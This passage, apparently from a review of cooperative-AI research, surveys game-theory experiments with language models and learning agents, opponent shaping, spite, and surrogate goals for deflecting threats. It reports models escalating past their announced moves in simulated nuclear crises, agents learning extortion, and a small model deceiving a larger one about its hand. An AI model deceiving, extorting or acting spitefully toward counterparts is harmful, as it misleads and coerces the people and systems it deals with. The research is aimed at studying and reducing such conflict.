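An experimenter can also fix the belief by telling a model who its counterpart is. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they faced an identical model, then had them play one-off games without communication. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best. Zero is the worst equilibrium in which both players behave alike, which can be easy to beat. In a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2, the players randomise in that equilibrium and get 1.2 each, while two copies that both choose the first option get 3 and 2.

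Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods and Battle of the Sexes. The 11 smaller open-weight models mostly did well when the players had to make the same choice. Several scored below −0.5 when the best outcome required different choices, because copies that reason alike tend to choose the same thing. Some also did badly in Battle of the Sexes, where Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88.

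The open-weight models had more trouble in games between teams of two or three agents. When they had three actions to choose from, most scored below zero in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two frontier models out of these games because of the cost.

They did not repeat the games with a different description of the counterpart, so the scores do not show how believing the counterpart is a copy affects play. Hayler and colleagues made that comparison in Cat and Dog and found that the belief made most models do worse. A perfect score in Battle of the Sexes is also not evidence of fairness or of coordination with other developers' models. Both equilibria have the same total payoff, so two copies can reach that total every time by always choosing the equilibrium that one player prefers. Another developer's model might refuse to do this.

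Similar reasoning among agents is a particular problem when they compete for limited capacity. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents, running on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent gained a point if it requested the resource when there was enough for everyone who asked, or held back when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. Too many agents made requests in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones, though other settings also differed between these runs.

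Mori and Johnson conclude that the agents often did worse than coin flips. They compare them with agents that randomise so that average demand equals capacity, which would overload a one-unit resource shared by three agents only 25.9% of the time. But the agents were instructed to maximise their own scores. In the equilibrium where all three make requests with the same probability, each does so half the time, and overloads happen in 50% of rounds. With four agents and two units, the equilibrium overload rate is about 57%. The smaller models' overload rate is therefore roughly what self-interested play would produce, while the larger models' rate is well above it. Agents that read the same attendance record in the same way will tend to forecast room in the same rounds, and their simultaneous requests then help to make the forecast wrong.

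The experiment does not show what these models expect by default. None of the agents knew that the others were language models, and some prompts told the agents what to expect. The "pessimist" prompt, for example, told the agent to assume that everyone else would show up.

### Forecasts recorded before each move

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) recorded each model's forecasts of its opponent's actions separately from its own actions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out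 nuclear war, and Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 on a scale the models could not see.

In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Each model faced different opponents, so these figures can't be used to rank their skill at prediction. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, by 43 points on average. At high levels of escalation, Claude often went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 mostly did what it had announced in these games and did not consider that Claude might be going further on purpose.

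We can distinguish some causes of a model's behavior when we have both its forecast and its action. Late in one game, Claude announced a move worth 175 points but made one worth 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack. It explained that its position was catastrophic and that it was deliberately going well beyond what it expected from GPT-5.2. An observer who saw only the move might have concluded that Claude feared an imminent attack. The models also never chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, whatever they forecast, which looks like a disposition.

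In two games with deadlines, Gemini wrongly forecast GPT-5.2's next move. In one, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited its habit of not following through when forecasting a conventional mobilisation for the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign worth 725 points, which the simulation's random accident rule raised to 1,000. In the other game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its early restraint was equally consistent with a cautious player and with one that is cautious only until time runs out. Clifton described this identification problem in 2021.

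Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, because there were only twenty-one games and the deadlines came with different scenarios. The prompts described one side's leadership as tolerant of risk, so the forecasts partly reflect that description. Asking for a forecast may also change the move that follows, and a model might not act on its forecast.

An agent's prior also includes beliefs about what its counterpart wants. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* infers such beliefs from the written reasoning of Gemini agents that did not know their opponents' payoffs. The agents regularly assumed that an opponent valued the outcome as they did, and gave the opponent's interests less weight when the market contradicted this assumption. The evidence comes from one model family, and some prompts encouraged cooperation. In the booking negotiation,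 the same assumption could lead the traveller's agent to overlook the site's cancellation risk.

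## How rewards and training partners change the equilibrium reached

A system's expectations and dispositions come from training, so a developer can change which equilibrium its system reaches by changing the rewards or the training partners. For example, in the stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier (4 each for a shared stag, 2 each if both take hares), going for the stag is worthwhile only if a hunter thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to join.

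Suppose two learners play this game repeatedly. Each makes the best choice given its current belief about the other, then shifts that belief towards what the other did. If both start out believing the other will hunt the stag with probability above 2/3, they both hunt it, become more confident and keep hunting it. If both start below 2/3, they take hares forever. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is its *basin of attraction*. If the starting beliefs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both are above 2/3 one time in nine and both are below it four times in nine.

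In the other four cases out of nine, one learner starts above the threshold and one below, and the result depends on how they learn. Suppose each learner moves its belief a tenth of the way towards what it has just seen. If one starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, the second passes 2/3 after two rounds and both go on to hunt the stag. If the second starts at 0.5 instead, the first falls below 2/3 after three rounds and both end up hunting hares.

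Payoffs that nobody receives at either equilibrium also move the boundary. If a lone stag hunter got −3 instead of 0, the threshold would rise from 2/3 to 5/6.

### Rewards that include the other player's payoff

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, ask what a developer can do when it controls only one of the learners. They call an agent *prosocial* if its reward includes its partner's payoff:

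Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ,

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two players' own payoffs and α is the weight on the partner's. In the stag hunt above, a hunter with weight α needs a belief of only 2/3 − α. The opposite of a prosocial agent subtracts a share β of its partner's payoff, which raises the threshold to (2 + β)/(3 − 3β).

| What the developer rewards | Belief needed to hunt the stag |
|---|---|
| own payoff minus a quarter of the partner's | 1 |
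| own payoff minus a tenth of the partner's | 0.78 |
| own payoff only | 0.67 |
| three quarters own payoff, one quarter the partner's | 0.42 |
| average of the two payoffs | 0.17 |

If both hunters subtract more than a quarter, hunting the stag together is no longer an equilibrium, because each would rather take a hare and leave the other with nothing. In the other direction, Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the stag's basin grows with either player's α. They also prove that one player with a high enough α can bring both learners to the stag from any starting point short of complete certainty. In this game, α must be above 2/3, which means that player cares more about the partner's payoff than their own.

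A smaller weight can still raise a learner's own payoff. Two selfish learners that each start with a belief of 0.5 that the other will hunt the stag take hares forever. If one developer rewards its learner with the average payoff, that learner hunts the stag from the first round. It gets nothing for four rounds while its partner's belief climbs past 2/3, and from the fifth round both hunt the stag. Over the first four rounds it gets 8 less than it would have by taking hares, and it makes up the loss by the end of round eight. Against a partner that never changes, it would hunt alone for 11 rounds before switching to hares and would lose 22. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore advise selfish play when the partner does not adapt enough.

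In experiments with the basic two-player stag hunt, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. With five players, one prosocial agent greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt if it was at the centre of a star, where the others played only with it, but it had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In a game where the lowest effort in the group determines what everyone gets, coordination stayed poor even when all five players were prosocial.

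Early exploration also affected which equilibrium the agents reached. In a grid game called Harvest, picking a young plant gives the picker 1 point, and picking a mature one gives both players 2. Agents playing at random often pick mature plants, so if one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait as well. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent and usually catches it while it is alone. That agent learns to avoid the stag, even if it is prosocial. Making only one agent prosocial helped little in this game.

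In all of these games, both players rank the equilibria the same way. They rank them differently in the asymmetric bargaining game, where matching on B pays (4, 1) and matching on S pays (2, 2). Prosocial rewards act as a fairness rule in this game. The average payoff is 2.5 at B and 2 at S, so two systems rewarded with the average both choose B from a 50-50 belief, whereas selfish systems would fail to match. The prosocial systems reach the utilitarian outcome, in which player 2 gets 1. Player 2's developer could get the same result by making only its own system prosocial. If only player 1's system is prosocial, the two still fail to match.

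### Spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes an agent that values revenge for its own sake, but not one that punishes only to deter future cheating.

Spite narrows the range of deals both sides will accept. The booking agents have $90 to divide. If each subtracts half of the other's gain from its own, neither accepts less than $30, and the range of acceptable prices shrinks from $910–$1,000 to $940–$970. Spite also makes conflict less bad for the agent that starts it, because that agent counts the other side's losses as gains.

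Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training could produce spite. Training could reward spite because it makes an agent's threats believable, so that others give in, or because harming others raises the agent's score. The agent could also pick up vengeful habits from human examples, because people often retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Finally, spite could be a side effect of training that generalises badly. The post offers these as hypotheses and reports no experiments.

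### What rare mistakes do to a convention

Populations of learners can drift between equilibria if they occasionally make mistakes. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, showed that these mistakes can select one convention in the long run. The convention that remains likely as mistakes become rarer is called *stochastically stable*. In two-by-two coordination games, it is the risk-dominant convention, which in the stag hunt is hunting hare.

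Thirty agents play a stag hunt, each choosing the best response to what the other 29 did in the last round. If all of them are hunting stag, ten mistakes in one round are enough to switch the group to hares, while switching back takes 21. If each agent errs 10% of the time, the group switches from stag to hares about once in 2,200 rounds and from hares to stag about once in 170 trillion.

At an error rate of 1%, even the move from stag to hare takes about four trillion rounds, so in practice the group keeps the convention it started with. In the asymmetric game, rare mistakes would not favor either convention, because B and S are equally stable. In both, mistakes by just over a third of the agents in one role are enough to make the agents in the other role start switching.

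### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

The learners so far treat the partner as part of the scenery. *Opponent shaping* takes into account that the partner is learning too. LOLA, the algorithm that Stastny and colleagues used in their 2021 experiments, assumes that the counterpart is about to take an ordinary learning step of size η. If each agent has a single adjustable setting, θ₁ and θ₂, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected payoffs, agent 1 changes its setting in proportion to

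∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is what an ordinary learner would use. In the second term, the last factor measures how agent 1's setting changes the direction agent 2 learns in, and the factor before it measures what agent 1 gains when agent 2's setting changes.

For example, let agent 2 help agent 1 with probability y, and let agent 1 return any help with probability x. Helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to the one who gets it. Then

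V₁ = 3y − xy and V₂ = 3xy − y.

At x = y = ½, the first term is −0.5, because returning help only lowers agent 1's payoff. An ordinary learner therefore returns less and less help. Once x falls below 1/3, helping lowers agent 2's payoff, so agent 2 learns to stop. The second term is 7.5η, so if η is above 1/15, LOLA makes agent 1 return more help, which teaches agent 2 to keep helping.

The same example shows how shaping can turn into *extortion*, which here means making cooperation the counterpart's best choice while keeping most of the gain. If agent 1 returns help just over a third of the time, agent 2 still gains slightly by helping and learns to do so every time. Agent 1 then gets almost 2.67 per round and agent 2 gets almost nothing. If agent 1 always returned help, each would get 2.

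LOLA models its counterpart incorrectly if the counterpart also anticipates learning. The computation LOLA requires also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

In February 2026, Weis and colleagues at Google got agents to cooperate without building in any model of how the partner learns. The agents played Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds. In each round, both agents got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other got −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents had to work out from the play which kind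 of partner they had.

The agents ended up cooperating with each other. Weis and colleagues then ran the stages separately to find out why:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to infer its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. Since the frozen agent adapts to whatever pays it best, the newcomer could make lopsided cooperation the better option.
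3. They paired two extortionists and let both go on learning. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, at first within a game and then through lasting changes to the networks.
4. Mixed training combines these pressures. The fixed strategies force an agent to stay adaptable, which leaves it open to extortion by other learners, and they are open to extortion in turn.

Removing the fixed strategies led to mutual defection, as did telling agents at the start which partner they faced. An agent that knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, and others cannot shape an agent that does not adapt. This may surprise anyone who hopes that better identification of counterparts will help, though the result concerns identification during training, not at deployment.

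The agents were small recurrent networks, far simpler than language models, and the third stage was fragile. With a standard learning algorithm in place of the study's own, some pairs of extortionists cooperated for a while and then went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has one obvious cooperative outcome, with equal payoffs, so the study does not test what happens when two agents extort each other over how to divide a gain. Finally, the learners had trained in the same pool, whereas two developers would each choose their own, and agents from different pools might expect different behavior from an unfamiliar partner.

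### Language models trained in social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models in three games where individual and joint interests conflict. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B. In another, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player receives a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each player sends a message, and then both say how many coins they want. If their claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Together, the players do best by telling the truth and giving all the coins to the one who values them more, which earns each an average of 50 per round. If both always claim everything, they average 27.5.

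Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model maximises its own reward against copies of itself, led to greedy play in all three games and in every model family tested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models had been more cooperative before training. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly but still demand all the coins.

To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted *Advantage Alignment*, a cheaper form of opponent shaping. The *advantage* of an action, A, is how much better it turned out than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces an action at time t in proportion to agent 1's own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

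A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ × (sum over earlier times k of γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ),

where A² is the other agent's advantage, γ discounts older events and β here sets the strength of the added term. If things have recently gone well for agent 1, the term reinforces actions that help agent 2. If they have gone badly, it discourages such actions. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

The next table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for the system named in each row:

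| | Against greedy | Against summed-reward | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed-reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

The summed-reward systems trained on the total of both players' rewards, so they are prosocial in Peysakhovich and Lerer's sense. They do very well with each other and very badly against greedy systems.

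If we treat the table as a learning game between two developers, it has two equilibria in which both choose the same system. Both choose a greedy system or both choose Advantage Alignment, since each is the best reply to itself. The summed-reward system is never a best reply, because a greedy one does slightly better against it. The choice between Advantage Alignment and greed is a stag hunt in which a developer does better with Advantage Alignment if it expects at least about one in ten counterparts to use it too. That figure is rough, since Advantage Alignment's self-play rewards had a standard deviation of 8.5 points between training runs. But it suggests that a reciprocating system is much less risky to deploy than an unconditionally generous one.

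The method is not reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3, broke down into malformed output. Training also requires the other agent's rewards, though the finished model does not. A developer has these rewards when its model practises with its own copies, but would not get them from a competitor. As in Weis and colleagues' study, the best joint outcome is obvious, and each player is favoured equally often on average.

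Variety among partners did not by itself produce cooperation in Piche and colleagues' experiments. Their models practised against earlier versions of themselves, and when the researchers kept these partners but removed the Advantage Alignment term, the models became greedy in every run. The older versions probably resemble one another far more than random strategies do, so an agent has less to infer about which one it faces. The two studies also used different games and networks, and neither establishes why the results differed.

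### Adding randomness to single out an equilibrium

Another approach rewards agents for keeping some randomness in their choices. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, use this *entropy regularisation* on teams of language models that solve problems together. They argue that such teams are unstable because one agent may follow a divide-the-work convention while another expects a debate. In the simplest version of their method, each agent picks an action with probability proportional to

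exp(expected payoff / τ),

where the *temperature* τ sets how random the choice is. Two agents are in equilibrium when each one's probabilities are the right response to the other's.

In the stag hunt, enough randomness leaves only one such equilibrium. At τ = 1, both agents hunt the stag about 20% of the time. At τ = 0.3, there is also an equilibrium in which both hunt it about 94% of the time, so the selection problem returns. The randomness that makes the equilibrium unique has a drawback in this game, because it favours the hare. Xie and colleagues prove that their equilibrium is unique if the pull towards randomness is strong enough compared with the agents' influence on one another. They acknowledge that this condition can be too strict for large models and treat it mainly as a guide to design.

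Their two methods, one that adjusts prompts and one that adjusts the models, raised scores on reasoning and planning tasks by an average of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points, respectively, over comparable methods. Both in effect assume one designer who sets the temperatures and trains the team towards a shared goal. Rival developers would first have to agree on the temperatures, and a developer whose preferred equilibrium disappears at the proposed setting would have a reason to refuse. Randomness can still help agents from separate training runs coordinate. In Hanabi, agents trained separately with the same method scored best together when training included a large bonus for randomness.

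### Do systems trained alone fail to cooperate?

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls current practice *solipsistic* because developers train on fixed text, tune against a fixed reward model and measure progress on fixed benchmarks, none of which respond to what the system does. After release, people, institutions and other AI systems do respond. It argues that the more aggressively a system exploits patterns in old data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour and break those patterns. Its performance then depends on which equilibrium the whole group reaches, and a powerful newcomer can tip the group into a bad one that is hard to leave.

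In one illustration, three restaurant-reservation systems compete in San Francisco in 2027. Each makes phantom bookings to secure tables for its users, and the restaurants' systems overbook in response. Fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables, although every system has done what its designers asked.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly capable system could not be relied on to predict how others will adapt, because past data cannot cover the effects of a system that has never been deployed, others will adapt to the predictions themselves, and there are too many possible combinations of behaviour to model. They add that a correct forecast would not give a system the right to impose an outcome on people who had no chance to contest it.

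The training experiments support part of this. In Piche and colleagues' study, ordinary learners treated the other player as part of the environment and became greedy. But they did practise with partners that were learning, and they still failed to cooperate. So did the agents in Weis and colleagues' study that practised only with learning partners. The agents that succeeded in that study spent half of their games with partners that never changed. Practice with adaptive partners is therefore not enough on its own, and practice with fixed partners can also be useful.

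Current language models also fit the thesis poorly. If Trivedi and colleagues describe today's training correctly, it has produced models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated 71.5% of the time in Affonso's social dilemmas, while further training *among* agents made Piche and colleagues' models greedy. Trivedi and colleagues could reply that they define cooperation differently, as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. A model that often picks the cooperative move may contribute little to that process. On this definition, though, the claim needs evidence that groups containing systems trained in today's way end up in worse equilibria than groups containing systems trained in another way. Their examples, which include pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, show that bad equilibria happen but do not provide that comparison.

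They also consider the objection that competition will eliminate uncooperative systems. They answer that this requires repeated dealings, partners who can recognise one another, and punishment that arrives before the damage builds up. Weis and colleagues' agents met two of these conditions, since they played 100 rounds against the same partner and could retaliate after each one, but an agent that books a room once from a stranger meets neither.

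The most practical proposal is *dynamic evaluation*, which tests a system against counterparts that change their strategies in response to it. This could catch failures that a fixed benchmark misses. Its designers would have to decide how the counterparts learn and how deeply they model the system under test. If two developers made those decisions differently, their systems could each pass their own developer's test and still fail when they interact with each other.

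### Training choices that push towards conflict

Rewarding an agent for doing better than its opponent is the simplest way to train for spite. With two players, this means subtracting the opponent's full payoff from the agent's own, which makes hunting hare the better choice in the stag hunt whatever the other player does. Caspar Oesterheld describes the same problem in tournaments in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. If prizes depend on rank, a contestant gains by inflicting a loss of 100 on an opponent, even at a small loss to itself. The incentive is weaker in a large field, where a given opponent is seldom a close rival.

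Oesterheld's solution is to split the contestants into two groups. Each contestant plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so nobody gains from an opponent's failure. However, each contestant meets about half as many opponents, which makes the scores less certain. A developer that selects among candidate models by playing them against each other could use the same arrangement. Macé and colleagues also recommend selecting on absolute performance and replacing zero-sum games in training with tasks that teach the same skills.

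Rewarding successful extortion can also select for spite, though less directly. In the earlier example, a stoppage costs the supplier 50 and the factory 100, so a supplier that cares only about its own payoff would rather not carry out its threat. If it counts more than half of the factory's loss as its own gain, carrying out the threat is worthwhile, and a factory that recognises this will pay. Training that rewards the supplier for the surcharges it collects would therefore favour such spite. But if the supplier counts more than two thirds of the factory's loss as its own gain, it prefers the stoppage even to receiving the surcharge, so paying no longer protects the factory.

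Training may not reveal how harsh the resulting punishments are. Macé and colleagues point out that if all the agents comply because they fear a permanent punishment, none of them carries it out during training, so training doesn't select against excessive severity. The punishment could first be carried out when the system meets a counterpart that expects a different equilibrium. Macé and colleagues want agents to remain capable of some punishment, and they acknowledge that an agent with a reputation for being less spiteful might receive worse offers. They expect this effect to be small because other agents may not notice that the agent has become less spiteful.

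An agent that trains against partners that always yield learns to expect others to yield. For example, a supplier's agent that collects 10 from every factory it threatens in training has no reason to learn restraint. If it carries out its threats after release and 30% of the factories it meets refuse, it loses 8 per threat on average, and each refusing factory loses 100.

Piche and colleagues produced a mild version of this when they trained a small model in Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. In some games it claimed to have the better hand because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Training against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result in a single run. When the frozen partner was an Advantage Alignment model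 that punished greed, the same training method produced an agent that cooperated.

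## Reducing the cost of failed bargaining

Better rewards and training partners can make two systems more likely to reach the same equilibrium, but they cannot guarantee it. Another line of research aims to reduce the losses when bargaining fails, without specifying which equilibrium the systems should play.

### Surrogate goals

Suppose Alice wants her competitor Bob out of the local market. Bob has delegated the decision to an AI agent, and Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves. If the agent refuses and she keeps her word, Alice is $100 poorer and Bob's business suffers. Now suppose Bob had told his agent beforehand to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but if it fails,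 Bob loses nothing. The example comes from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026).

Bob has given his agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what he really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

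In the earlier example, a stoppage costs the supplier 50 and the factory 100. Suppose the factory's agent has a surrogate goal of preventing the supplier from burning 50 of its own money, and cares about this as much as preventing a stoppage. The supplier can then threaten to burn the money instead, and its calculation stays the same. A supplier that overestimates how much the agent wants to avoid this still makes the threat, and the factory still refuses. But the supplier then loses 50 and the factory loses nothing, whereas a stoppage would have cost them 150 in total. The surrogate goal doesn't reduce the factory's loss when extortion succeeds, because an agent that gives in still pays the surcharge of 10.

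Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive as they were. If it makes them less attractive, threateners have a reason to punish the change by targeting the original goal, and if it makes them more attractive, there will be more threats. The surrogate goal should also have no effect when nobody is making threats. In Baumann's example, an agent that fears for its life comes to dread platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across, which hardly ever occur naturally.

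Keeping threats equally attractive is difficult when the target does not know the threatener's costs. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as an obstacle. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who privately knows how much each threat would cost to carry out, including any damage to its reputation. Suppose hostile advertising costs some of Bob's competitors $80 and others $120. If Bob's agent minds only when a competitor burns $120, those who can advertise for $80 will keep threatening to advertise. If burning $80 is enough, competitors whose advertising would cost $120 can now make a threat that costs $80 to carry out.

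Another problem arises when a supplier's threats are believable only because it is spiteful. It would not burn its own money, since that would not hurt the factory, so it has to threaten the stoppage.

Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea, but objected that surrogate goals are unstable. He argued that an agent that truly minds money being burned has the same reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to drop it. Baumann replied that the agent must also commit to keeping its new goals, for instance by valuing them for their own sake.

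### Improving the outcome without predicting it

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), call a *safe Pareto improvement*. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the agents play a game G as well as they can, and let uᵢ be principal i's own payoff. A changed game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every principal i, with certainty.

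In the main example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or not. An army is always worth having, because it can invade a country without one, so by default both commissions raise one. If both then demand the desert, there is a war.

The countries can instead tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one.

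| What the commissions choose | Result by default | Result under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| both demand | war | peaceful standoff |
| only one demands | that country gets the desert | that country gets the desert |
| both refrain | neither takes the desert | neither takes the desert |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, but their options have new labels. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents play two such *isomorphic* games the same way, and that removing an option that is always worse than another does not affect the agents' choice. The commissions therefore demand the desert in exactly the cases where they would have demanded it with armies.

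Nobody has to predict how often that is. If both demand with probability w, the new instructions raise country i's expected payoff by

w × [uᵢ(standoff) − uᵢ(war)],

which is never negative. A fixed settlement would require a forecast. In this game, getting the desert is worth 2 and an even outcome is worth 1. A country that is confident the other will back down would reject the even outcome, and both countries may be confident. The safe improvement leaves each country's hopes of winning intact and changes only the outcome that neither wants.

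Sometimes one side can make the change alone. In another example, two robots each choose between two projects and do better if they choose the same one. Robot 1 is tempted to steal a shared resource, so Robot 2 guards it, which slows both down. If Robot 1's owner only ruled out theft, Robot 1's payoffs from the two projects would change, and Robot 2's owner might fear ending up with the less favoured project more often. So Robot 1's owner rules out theft and also tells Robot 1 to value each combination of projects as it did when theft and guarding were expected. Robot 2 no longer needs to guard the resource, and the choice of project stays the same. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the approach to a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play.

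The assumption that agents play isomorphic games alike is doubtful for language models. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels can matter when people look for a focal point, but leave such context out of their model. In Hayler and colleagues' Cat and Dog game, GPT models played differently when the signals were coloured lights, although the payoffs were the same. A developer would therefore have to train or build an agent to treat isomorphic games alike.

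### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to do this for threats. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn an equal amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas, which the agent should ignore.

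They compared four methods:

- *Prompting* explains surrogate goals to the model and asks it to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning* trains the model to respond to surrogate threats as it normally responds to ordinary ones.
- A *three-step scaffold* uses a separate conversation for each step. The model first decides whether there is a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version.
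- A *fine-tuned scaffold* follows the same steps but trains the model to do the rewriting.

The scaffold uses separate conversations because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat if its input shows that the threat is harmless. At the last step, the model's input contains only an ordinary threat.

To measure how well the responses matched, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat. If p is the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat and p′ is the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate one, the score is

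average over scenarios of (p′ − p)²,

with a correction for sampling error. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points. Comparing averages alone would have been misleading. An agent that usually gives in to one threat and resists another could do the reverse with the surrogate versions and still have the same average, but threateners would then have a reason to choose their threats selectively.

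In the next table, the second column ranks the match, and the third shows roughly how much each method changed behaviour in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

| Method | Match between responses | Change outside threats, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | best | about 9 |
| Three-step scaffold | close second | 1 to 5, depending on the model |
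| Prompting, with written reasoning | much worse | just over 5 |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | much worse | more than 10 |

Fine-tuning the rewriting step also gave better results than prompting. The plain prompt substantially lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on unrelated capability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. The scaffold and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the scaffold because it had the fewest side effects.

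Before the test, the researchers adjusted the instructions to correct two tendencies in the models. Some models tended never to give in to any threat, which would have made a perfect match meaningless, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The results therefore describe agents that had a good deal of guidance.

The researchers did all the fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are also far behind the models of 2026. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the scaffold gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers tried both fine-tuning and the scaffold only on GPT-3.5, so the small gap between the two methods is weak evidence about which would work better on a current model. A newer model would probably rewrite threats more reliably, but it might also be more likely to detect that burned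 money does its user no harm.

The experiment also tested only the target's behavior, not whether a threatening agent would switch to burning money. The target could only give in or refuse. A real business might respond to hostile advertising with its own advertisements, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

### Choosing among the improvements

Many safe improvements may be available, and the principals may disagree about which to use. In the asymmetric game, where matching on B gives (4, 1), matching on S gives (2, 2) and a mismatch gives both players nothing, they could agree to replace every mismatch with B, with S, or with a coin flip between the two. Each option is safe, but player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S, so they face the same dispute when choosing the replacement.

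Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this problem. They point out that a player can still gain by accepting whichever safe improvement the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. But if a player is known to do this, its counterpart has a strong reason to demand the safe improvement most lopsided in its own favor.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for players that are computer programs able to read each other's code. Each program has a default way of playing. If the two defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both players as the default outcome. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise the programs play their defaults.

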